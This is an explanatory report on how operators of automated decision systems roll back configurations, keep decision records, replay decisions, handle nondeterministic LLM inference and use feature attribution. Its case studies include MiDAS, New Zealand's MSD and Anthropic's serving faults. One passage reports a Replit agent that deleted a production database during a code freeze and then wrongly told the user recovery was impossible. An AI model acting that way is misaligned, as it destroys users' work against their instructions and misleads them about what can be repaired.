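# Rollback, debugging and update management for AI systems that take binding decisions

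## Three things that can be rolled back: the model, the decision and its effects

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions or helps people make them. Public agencies use such systems to check benefit claims and look for fraud, banks use them to set credit limits and freeze accounts, and ride-hailing platforms use them to suspend drivers. Newer systems called agents, built on large language models, also act on other software by running commands, sending messages and deleting files. When one of these systems goes wrong, its operator usually has to find and fix the fault while new cases keep arriving, and also deal with the cases the system has already decided.

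Switching a system off affects only new cases. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) counted 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, 31 of them after the system had gone into use. The count is not a failure rate, because the team found the systems through keyword searches and tips from experts. It also includes systems that only inform an official. But for any of the 31 that did decide cases, stopping the system did not undo the decisions it had already made.

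### Binding decisions and advice

A *binding decision* is an automated output that takes effect on a person, an account or a system without a further human decision. For example, a fraud score is advisory if an official reads it before deciding whether to stop a payment, but the same score from the same model is binding if software stops the payment whenever the score passes 0.8.

Data protection law has a similar boundary. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, adds that a human must review the case before the organisation applies the decision and must have the authority to change it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement.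 Designing the system does not count as involvement either. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, so the manager has made the decision.

The legal category is narrower than that of binding decisions. It covers only decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects, and the ICO excludes software that just applies a rule a human has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. Refusing a card and deleting a database record are both binding decisions in the wider sense, because either can be wrong and someone may have to correct it.

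In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over the automatic deactivation of drivers' accounts, and Uber has appealed. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French regulator that took up the drivers' complaint, no human was involved in deactivations for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers could not earn while their accounts were blocked. It is unclear from the notice whether written rules or a learned model made the decisions.

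In practice, the boundary between advice and a binding decision is less clear. An official who approves every recommendation makes the advice close to binding, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A system that takes binding decisions has no human to filter its outputs, and where there is one, little is known about how much they filter out. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that researchers have mostly not tested whether arbitrary differences between models carry through to the final decisions people make.

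### Configuration, decisions and effects

Three separate things may need restoring after a fault.

A system's *configuration* is everything that determines its behaviour at a given moment: the model's weights (the numbers set in training), its prompts (standing written instructions), thresholds, rules, the pipeline that feeds it data, the tools it can use and the software that runs it. *Rollback* means returning the running system to an earlier configuration.

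It is tempting to equate the configuration with the model, and that can send a diagnosis in the wrong direction. Claude Code, a programming agent, got worse for some users in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes, none of them to the weights:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before it answers, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
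- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, and users saw forgetful, repetitive behaviour. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

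The changes reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline, and the company's own tests did not reproduce it at first.

*Same Model, Different People* (2026) kept the model, the analyst's choices and the records fixed, and varied only the numerical conditions under which the computer ran the calculation. Verdicts in fairness audits still changed. An operator who restores old weights on new serving software has therefore not quite restored the old configuration.

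The *decisions* are the outputs the system has already issued. Rollback does not change them. Setting aside or replacing a decision is a *reversal*, which requires a separate action, either case by case or in bulk.

An *effect* is a change that a decision makes in the world, such as money being withheld, a message being read or a debt being passed to a collector. A refund can undo some effects, but others are permanent, and an operator can only offset them with a new action, called a compensating action.

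An agency may change a system years before it reverses the system's past decisions and repairs their effects, as happened with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS from 2013 to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. The system was rule-based, and *Robogovt* (Ng, 2025) describes it as treating any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct. The agency changed the system in 2015 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), but this did not undo the accusations already issued. The agency did not announce the result of a full review until August 2017. The review covered 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people, and the agency had reversed 85% of them and was refunding $20.8 million (Michigan Building Trades, 2017, *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds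 for false jobless fraud*).

The effects outlasted the reversals too. The state had taken money from wages and tax refunds, and some of those accused had lost homes to foreclosure or gone bankrupt. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the agency changed the system. WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that 3,206 people qualified and that their financial losses totaled $5,159,693. They were to get that money back in full and split a further $3 million equally, and some were also to receive hardship awards. Repaying seized wages does not restore a credit history or a lost home, and Carr reports that claimants were still failing credit checks in 2024.

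Uber's case is similar but smaller in scale. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber's statement that its current policies include human review and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts by automated means alone. Those policies describe how the system works now. The fine concerns earlier deactivations, and reversing those would not by itself restore the weeks of income a driver lost.

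Reversing a decision or its effects doesn't necessarily fix the system that made it, either. A claimant who wins an appeal gets her own fraud finding set aside, but the rule that produced it goes on producing others. An operator can also restore the effects without correcting the fault or its cause. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, discusses an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a user's production database during a code freeze and then told him that recovery was impossible. He restored the database anyway. Engineers call that a rollback too, but it restored only the data. The agent's configuration was unchanged, so it could have deleted the database again. At the opposite extreme, Vanlightly gives the example of an email that the wrong recipient has read, which can't be undone by changing the agent or correcting its decision.

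### Written rules and learned models

MiDAS did a great deal of damage, but its central fault was simple. The program treated a mismatch in the data as fraud. A programmer can look for the lines of code that do this, change them, and search for the cases that triggered them. Rules interact, so large rule systems are harder to untangle, but in principle someone can still find the reason for each decision in the code.

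A learned model has no line of code that states why a claim failed. Its developers start with past cases whose answers they know, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. When a new claim arrives, the software combines the claim's data with the weights in a long calculation that produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into yes or no. An engineer who opens the model file finds a long list of weights, and no single weight stands for "income does not match".

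The difference matters most for repair. Retraining can alter all the weights together, so it can change any decision, including ones unrelated to the fault. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) gives a sense of how many decisions can change. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained image classifiers on five kinds of medical images, from blood cells to breast ultrasound, making 50 copies for each combination of dataset and model design. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. With two exceptions among all the models in the main experiment, statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy between copies in the same group. Yet at least one copy disagreed with the others on 1.2% to 50% of the images, depending on the combination.

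The 50% figure counts every image on which any of fifty copies disagreed with the others, whereas an operator who retrains once compares only two models. For a pair, Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that two independently trained copies should disagree about as often as each one errs, if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of cases would then disagree on roughly 5%. The copies tended to agree on images that nearly all of them classified correctly, so although retraining can change any decision, it mostly changes the difficult ones.

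The same problem arises outside medical imaging. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies it in a machine-learning tool that has been used for over 15 years to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. The tool's assessments are advisory, not binding. The paper proposes comparing several similarly accurate models and giving each inmate the lowest risk among them, so that the result doesn't depend on which model happened to be chosen. This approach deliberately favours leniency.

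Retraining also lets past decisions affect the configuration. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes the usual routine of training a model on new data, deploying it and then repeating both steps. Each deployed model influences the data from which its successor learns. If an agency recorded every automated refusal as fraud and later retrained on those records, any wrong refusals that nobody had reversed would count as correct answers, and the new model would learn to repeat them. Hardt studies whether such loops settle down. Earlier results show that they do when the model's influence on the data is small, but they may still settle on a mistake. Correcting old decisions can therefore be part of repairing the model, as well as a duty to the people concerned.

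### An agency that decides 10,000 claims a day

The later calculations use an invented example. An agency makes binding yes-or-no decisions on 10,000 claims a day, and a "no" stops the payment. It uses a learned model, A, and has trained a possible replacement, B. Before choosing between them, its staff run both models on 10,000 past claims whose correct answers they know.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
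|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A right** | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| **A wrong** | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| **Total** | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Model A is 95% accurate and model B is 96% accurate. The 150 claims that A decides correctly and B decides wrongly are called *negative flips*. We assume throughout that live claims resemble the test claims, so the same proportions hold on an ordinary working day, although real agencies cannot take this for granted.

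### The order of work after a suspected fault

Suppose complaints pile up and someone at the agency suspects a fault. The work then runs in this order: stop or contain, find, diagnose, repair, release, correct.

The agency has to contain a fault before anyone understands its cause, because diagnosis is slow. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the root cause of its caching bug, and 15 days passed between the faulty release and the fix. At 10,000 claims a day, the agency would have issued 150,000 decisions under a faulty configuration in that time. To contain the fault, it could switch the system off, have staff review every refusal before it takes effect, or roll back to an earlier configuration. All three options have drawbacks. For example, people with valid claims wait longer while the system is off, and staff who can review a few hundred refusals a day may receive many more.

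Next the agency has to find the *affected group*, all the people or records that the fault may have affected. This depends on what it stored about each decision at the time. To diagnose the fault, the agency works out which part of the configuration caused it; the weights are only one possible cause. It then repairs that part and tests the result for both the old error and new ones. After testing, it releases the repaired version into service, ideally in a way that limits the damage if the repair is faulty.

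Correction means reversing wrong decisions and doing whatever the agency can about their effects. It comes last on the list because the agency can't finish it without knowing who was affected and what went wrong. The agency can start much earlier on cases that are already clear, and there is no reason to make a claimant whose rent depends on a stopped payment wait for model B.

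## Recording decisions so that they can be found, rerun and traced to a fault

In August 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) knew it had wrongly suspended people's benefits, but it could not say how many people were affected or for how long. A law passed the year before required many claimants to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks, and the ministry suspended payments to people who missed the deadline. According to the Otago Daily Times' *People missed out on benefit payments after second MSD error*, some people had sent in what the ministry asked for, but their payments stopped because staff had not finished processing it by the deadline. The ministry could not give a total because the information was in individual client files.

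To get the total, staff had to open the files, and by 10 September they had gone through 51,000 of them one at a time. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports 2,460 people on a main benefit, with an average back payment of NZ$390, and 11,990 people on supplementary help such as housing support, with an average of NZ$140. These counts may be too low. The Otago Daily Times' *More beneficiaries may have had payments wrongly suspended* reports that the ministry would not say how many others the problem might have affected.

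The suspensions came from a written rule and a backlog, not from a learned model. MSD had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did, so replies took staff longer to handle. It is unclear from MSD's account whether software or an official applied each suspension, so some may not have been binding decisions, but the record-keeping problem is the same in both cases.

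The same law stopped the Winter Energy Payment for thousands of pensioners, because nobody had written an exemption for it. MSD had already counted 14,862 people affected by this fault before the September review raised the figure to 16,270. MSD doesn't explain why this fault was so much easier to count than the backlog cases. A likely reason is that a database search can find suspended payments of a given type, whereas finding the backlog cases requires the date each reply arrived.

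Complaints need to be searchable too. A staff member raised the energy payment problem on 30 April, but senior leaders did not hear of it until 13 August. The Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* reports that the complaints had looked like individual clients' concerns, and that the ministry had not seen the pattern.

### What a decision record holds

A *decision record* is the stored inputs, configuration, output and effects of one decision. For the claims agency in the earlier example, a usable record would have these fields:

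| Field | What the agency stores | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Case and dates | Who the decision concerns; when information arrived, when someone processed it, when the decision took effect | Finding and counting the affected group |
| Inputs | The data as they stood at the moment of decision, with the source of each item | Rerunning the case; spotting bad data |
| Configuration | A version identifier for the weights, prompts, thresholds, rules, input pipeline, tools and serving software | Finding every case that one faulty version decided |
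| Running conditions | Random seed, sampling settings, type of hardware, which server handled the case | Reproducing the output |
| Output | The score as well as the yes or no | Separating close calls from clear ones |
| Human involvement | Who looked at the case, when, what they saw and what they changed | Telling binding decisions from advice |
| Effects | References to the payment stopped, the letter sent, the debt passed on | Repairing the consequences |

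A version identifier has to identify only one thing. A label such as "claims-model-latest" is useless a year later, because engineers will have pointed it at several different files. A hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents, is safer because it changes whenever the contents do.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses one formula to list everything that a large language model's output y depends on, y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B). Here x is the prompt, s is the random seed, and M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, meaning the serving software, the type of processor and the way several processors share the work. T is a set of fixed values that control which calculation routines the server uses. An operator can store all of these. B, the other requests the server was handling at the same moment, also affects the output but is much harder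 to store.

Records for agents need more fields, because many agents carry information from one task to the next. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that a stored preference can silently set the details of a later action, and a saved credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to lapse. A record of only the latest instruction would not explain what such an agent did. They want each stored item to carry its source, time and the processing that produced it, and every outside effect to remain traceable to the stored item that authorised it. The 435 works they surveyed concentrate more on how agents accumulate and retrieve such information than on how to govern or recover it.

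The software should also save the record of a decision before acting on it, then add the result of the action. If it stops a payment and then crashes before saving the record, the agency has a stopped payment and no record of the decision to stop it.

### Two dates for every fact

An ordinary database overwrites old values with new ones, which makes past decisions hard to understand. *Bitemporal storage* avoids this by keeping, with each fact, the date it became true and the date the system recorded it.

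Suppose the agency pays claimants whose monthly income is below 2,000. One claimant's income falls from 2,400 to 1,500 on 1 June. The system refuses her claim on 15 June, and staff enter the change in her income on 20 June.

| Monthly income | True from | Recorded on |
|---:|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1 January | 5 January |
| 1,500 | 1 June | 20 June |

In July an engineer looks into the refusal. If the database held only the current value, she would see an income of 1,500 and conclude that the model or a rule had gone wrong. With both dates, she can run two queries. The first uses only entries recorded by 15 June and returns an income of 2,400 for that day, so the system did what its builders intended and its configuration needs no repair. The second uses all entries recorded to date and returns 1,500 for the same day, so the claimant was entitled to the money and the decision needs to be corrected.

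In New Zealand, the ministry needed a third date, the date of receipt, because replies had reached it but were processed late. A single "last updated" field is not enough to judge a case like that of the 84-year-old pensioner described in The Spinoff's *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’*. On 25 July he received a letter dated 21 July about a deadline of 28 July, although he had already been to his local office.

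The two entries in the table also show how an *append-only log* works. Staff never edit or delete an entry; they correct it by adding another. The log preserves mistakes because the system acted on them. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry later breaks the chain of hashes, and a check will reveal the change.

### Storage, privacy and retention

Storage is the smallest cost, at least for ordinary claims. If each record takes 20 kilobytes, 10,000 claims a day come to 200 megabytes, or 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. Archiving the model may take more space. A language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, fills 140 gigabytes, and the agency needs a copy of every version that took binding decisions. An agent that reads long documents or saves screenshots will also produce far larger records than a claims model.

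Privacy is a more serious problem, because a record good enough to rerun a decision contains everything the agency knew about the person. Strict access rules protect people but slow down repairs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this happening with faults in the service that runs its Claude models. Internal controls limit when engineers can open users' conversations, particularly those that nobody has reported as feedback, and this kept them from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

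Data protection law generally forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but faults can take years to surface. Under a two-year retention limit, Michigan's unemployment agency would have deleted its earliest MiDAS records long before it completed its full review.

One compromise is to keep the full inputs for a limited time and a minimal index of dates, version identifiers, outcomes and contact details for much longer. The agency couldn't rerun a decision from the index alone, but it could at least produce a count, which the New Zealand ministry lacked. An append-only log can also accommodate deletion if the agency encrypts each person's data with a separate key and destroys the key when deletion is due. The entry stays in place, but no one can read it. Copies elsewhere are easy to miss, and Ding and colleagues list half-completed deletion among the problems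 of agents that keep information.

### Replaying a decision

*Replay* means running a recorded decision again, with the same configuration or a changed one. It goes like this:

1. Load the inputs as the system had them at the time, without later corrections.
2. Rebuild the configuration from its version identifiers.
3. Cut the copy off from the outside world. A stand-in replaces each tool and returns the answer in the record, so that the replay can't stop a second payment or send another letter.
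4. Run the unchanged configuration and compare the result with the record at every stage: the prepared inputs, the score, the decision.
5. If everything matches, change one thing and run it again.

The result of the fifth step is hard to interpret without the fourth. If the unchanged configuration already gives a different answer, the engineer can't tell whether her change made any difference. A mismatch may mean that the record is incomplete, for example because the pipeline consulted a database that nobody logged or read the current date from the server's clock.

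Agents cause a further difficulty at the fifth step, because a changed agent may call a tool that the original never called. The record then contains no response to that call, so the engineer must simulate one or stop the replay at that point.

A rerun can also differ from the original even when the record is complete and the configuration is correct. Language models often give different results when rerun on the same input, though a small model running on one ordinary processor will normally give the same score each time.

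### Why the same language model can answer differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. This random choice, called sampling, is enough to make two runs differ. An operator can remove this variation by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Alternatively, the operator can store the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the documentation of a widely used serving program, describes a seed that can differ for each request, so a decision record can include it as a field.

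Neither step is enough on an ordinary server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which Horace He and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

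The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in these calculations to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

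The order of addition changes because the server handles language model requests in batches, and its kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. Many engineers assumed the cause was that the thousands of small processors on a graphics chip (GPU) finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. The same matrix multiplication on the same data, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives exactly the same result each time.

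*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When a request is alone in its batch, the kernel splits the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests in the batch, both processors are already busy, so one of them adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two totals can differ in their last digits. The difference depends on the number and length of the other requests, not their contents, but nobody sending a request can know how busy the server will be.

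A difference in the last digit is usually too small to matter, except when two tokens are almost equally probable. The last digit then determines which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. In the 80 requests they plot, the two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs had almost nothing in common.

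Xin and colleagues found that varying only the load on a standard server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also varied the number and type of GPUs. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), their results on a set of competition mathematics problems varied across 12 set-ups by up to 9% in accuracy and up to 9,000 tokens in answer length.

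These long worked answers can diverge at many points. When a model gives a single score for a claim, the decision changes only if the score is almost exactly on the threshold. A claimant with such a score could still lose a payment because other people's claims arrived in the same second. This is another reason to store the score, since it lets the agency find the claims where rounding could have changed the decision.

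### What repeatable output costs

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but processing was slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds on a standard server took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that building such kernels into SGLang slowed it by about 34% on average.

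In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. They suggest this may be why operators mostly reserve repeatable output for debugging and verification. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups, and discards and regenerates any that don't match. More than half of requests needed no regeneration, and requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check.

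Two systems from 2026 reduce the slowdown further. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels but pad the batch to a constant size while the model writes its answer, and process each prompt separately. In their tests, throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with kernels that ignore batch size. Xin and colleagues fix only the few values through which the batch influences the choice of kernel. Their system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs. These figures come from different models and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that the slowdown is becoming a weaker reason not to make decisions repeatable.

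An agency that handles 10,000 claims a day may not be able to blame varying batch sizes for decisions it can't reproduce. That volume averages one claim every 8.6 seconds. If the agency runs its own server and each claim takes less time than that, it could process claims one at a time, so the batch size would never vary. An agency that rents a model from a provider usually can't control the batch size.

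The guarantees also hold only for a fixed configuration. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version, number format and the way processors share the work. An agency that replaces its GPUs may therefore no longer be able to replay exactly the decisions it made on the old ones. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents a method for getting identical results on different types of GPU by restricting all the arithmetic to one standardised operation.

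An engineer usually can't exactly replay a past decision that ran on a standard server, but can replay it 100 times under realistic load. If all 100 replays refuse the claim, rounding didn't cause the refusal. A 60 to 40 split would mean that the system had no stable answer for this person, which deserves its own investigation. Making the output repeatable would hide the split without fixing the instability, since a server can produce the same arbitrary answer every time.

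### Searching for the faulty part

If a claim fails under the new configuration but passes under the old one, the engineer can first find out which component is responsible. She replays the claim once for each component, with that component restored to its old version and all the others at their new versions. Explaining what the model relied on may help later.

Restoring the old pipeline can make the claim pass even when the pipeline isn't solely to blame, because components interact. Suppose the new pipeline sends a missing income as zero, where the old one left it blank. The old rules treated a zero as a low income and paid the claim, but the new rules treat it as an incomplete form and refuse the claim.

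| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Old pipeline** | Paid | Paid |
| **New pipeline** | Paid | Refused |

Restoring either component cures the fault, so the engineer would blame whichever she tried first. To catch this, she also has to start from the old configuration and introduce one new component at a time. Here neither does any harm alone, which shows that the fault lies in the combination. If no single restoration helps but several new components each do harm when introduced alone, that points to two or more separate faults. The seven kinds of component listed in the decision record give 21 pairs to test and 128 combinations in all, so it makes sense to go beyond single swaps only when their results are inconsistent.

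Once she has found the faulty component, she needs to find the change that broke it. If 100 changes separate the last good version from the current one, she can *bisect* the history by replaying the claim on the middle version, keeping the half that contains the break, and repeating. Each replay halves the number of candidates, so seven are enough. Bisecting only works if she can run every intermediate version and each replay clearly passes or fails. Replays don't give a clear result when the fault is intermittent.

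### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's postmortem describes a search for faults in which almost none of these conditions held. In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. The company couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't start investigating until late August. It eventually found three faults, all in the software and hardware that served the models. Most of Claude's answers are not binding decisions, but a model that decides claims could run on the same kind of servers.

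The first fault was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread load across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Some users were affected more than others, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September.

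On 25 August a faulty setting went live on the servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

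The events behind the remaining fault began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th) they deployed a proper fix for the precision problem and removed the workaround. They did not know that it had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

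Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score may barely change. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Since each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected the increase with the change to load balancing.

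Bisection would have been difficult too. If a fault affects a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one bad request, an engineer needs 373 tests if p is 0.8% and 18 if it is 16%. Tests from one session wouldn't be independent, because its requests tended to return to the same server. A bisection that started from the jump in complaints would have led to the change of 29 August. Undoing that change would have reduced the misrouting but left the routing error, which dated from 5 August.

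The postmortem gives little detail on how engineers isolated the routing error and the stray characters. It credits users' reports of specific changes and examples, and patterns across different uses. A record of which server handled each request would have let someone compare complaints by server type, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it had such a record. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

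The dropped-token symptom varied with the operations that ran before and after it and with whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers reduced the problem to a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. Running the same code on both is a component swap in which only the hardware changes. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

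The engineers could not establish exactly which models the fault had affected. They confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back that model's software on 4 September. Users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault, and the engineers rolled back its software on 12 September. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

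## Explaining what the model relied on

Suppose the engineer at the claims agency has swapped each component in turn and found that the system rejects the claim only with the new model's weights. She still doesn't know why the new model rejects it.

In this example the model gives each claim a risk score between 0 and 1, and the software refuses any claim that scores above 0.8. The disputed claim scored 0.9, and the claimant had recently moved house. The engineer could look for the inputs that raised the score, the change that would have reversed the decision, or the training examples that led the model to decide this way. If the model is a language model, she could also study the calculation inside it.

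### Dividing the score among the inputs

*Feature attribution* estimates how much each input contributed to one score. The software needs the model, the disputed case and a set of other cases to compare it with. Many tools use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose the model has only two inputs, income and address. To get the score for income alone, the software keeps this claimant's income, fills in addresses from other claims, and averages the results.

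| Inputs taken from this claim | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Income only | 0.5 |
| Address only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the software adds income first, the score rises by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. If it adds income after address, the score rises by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9. Income's share is the average of these two increases, 0.4. Address adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. The shares add up to 0.7, the difference between this claim's score of 0.9 and the average score of 0.2.

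With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average score when the software takes only the inputs in S from the claim. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half.

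Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so the software usually needs a shortcut. KernelSHAP estimates the shares from a sample of subsets, and TreeSHAP uses the structure of models built from decision trees to calculate them faster. LIME, a related method that doesn't use Shapley values, fits a linear formula to the model's scores for slightly altered copies of the case.

The shares don't show how much of the score comes from the combination of inputs. Income alone adds 0.3 and address alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 comes from the combination, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between them. Another reasonable method, measuring how far the score falls when one input is removed, gives 0.5 for income and 0.4 for address, which add up to 0.9. *GRANITE* (2026) names such interactions and correlation between inputs as the two main sources of disagreement between methods. If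 people in some districts earn much less than others, filling in addresses at random creates claims that hardly ever occur. Filling them in only from people with similar incomes avoids this, but then some of the effect of address is attributed to income.

### Whether attributions agree, and whether they help

Engineers who apply several explanation methods to the same case often get different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order, and a correlation of 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. In the *XALIGN* (2026) case studies, which include German credit data, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes differed on whether an input raised or lowered a prediction.

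Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that many of the methods calculate different quantities, so we shouldn't expect their results to match. But an engineer with a claim to fix still has to choose between the results, and knowing that each is correct by its own definition doesn't tell her which input to repair. It is more worrying if one method ranks the inputs differently on each run with the same settings.

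One way to check an attribution is to remove the inputs it ranks highest, retrain the model, and see how much accuracy falls. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark of this kind in which many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Attributions may also change when the model is updated. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the explanation method fixed and examines how different models that make the same predictions can still get different explanations.

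Attribution has helped to find at least one real fault. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) concerns models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly. The dataset, ASSISTments 2009, contained duplicate rows for questions that involved several skills, so the input for a pupil's recent accuracy could include the answer the model was supposed to predict. That input ranked first of thirteen, with an average attribution of 1.384. Tests that removed inputs exposed the problem, which overall accuracy does not reliably reveal. After the researchers rebuilt the data, the input's attribution fell to 0.213 and its rank to fifth, and they withdrew conclusions they had drawn from the old ranking. The fault was in the data pipeline, so an engineer who has blamed the weights may also have to check the data.

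There is less evidence that attributions help people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the results of user studies as mixed, and notes that researchers mostly evaluate explanations without users. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a large experiment on whether seeing which parts of a picture had mattered helped people understand image models. None of the methods helped them understand the models' failures. One possible reason is that a highlighted region shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Similarly, a claims officer who learns that "address" contributed 0.3 can't tell whether the model reacted to the district, the recent move or a missing flat number.

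### The smallest change that reverses the decision

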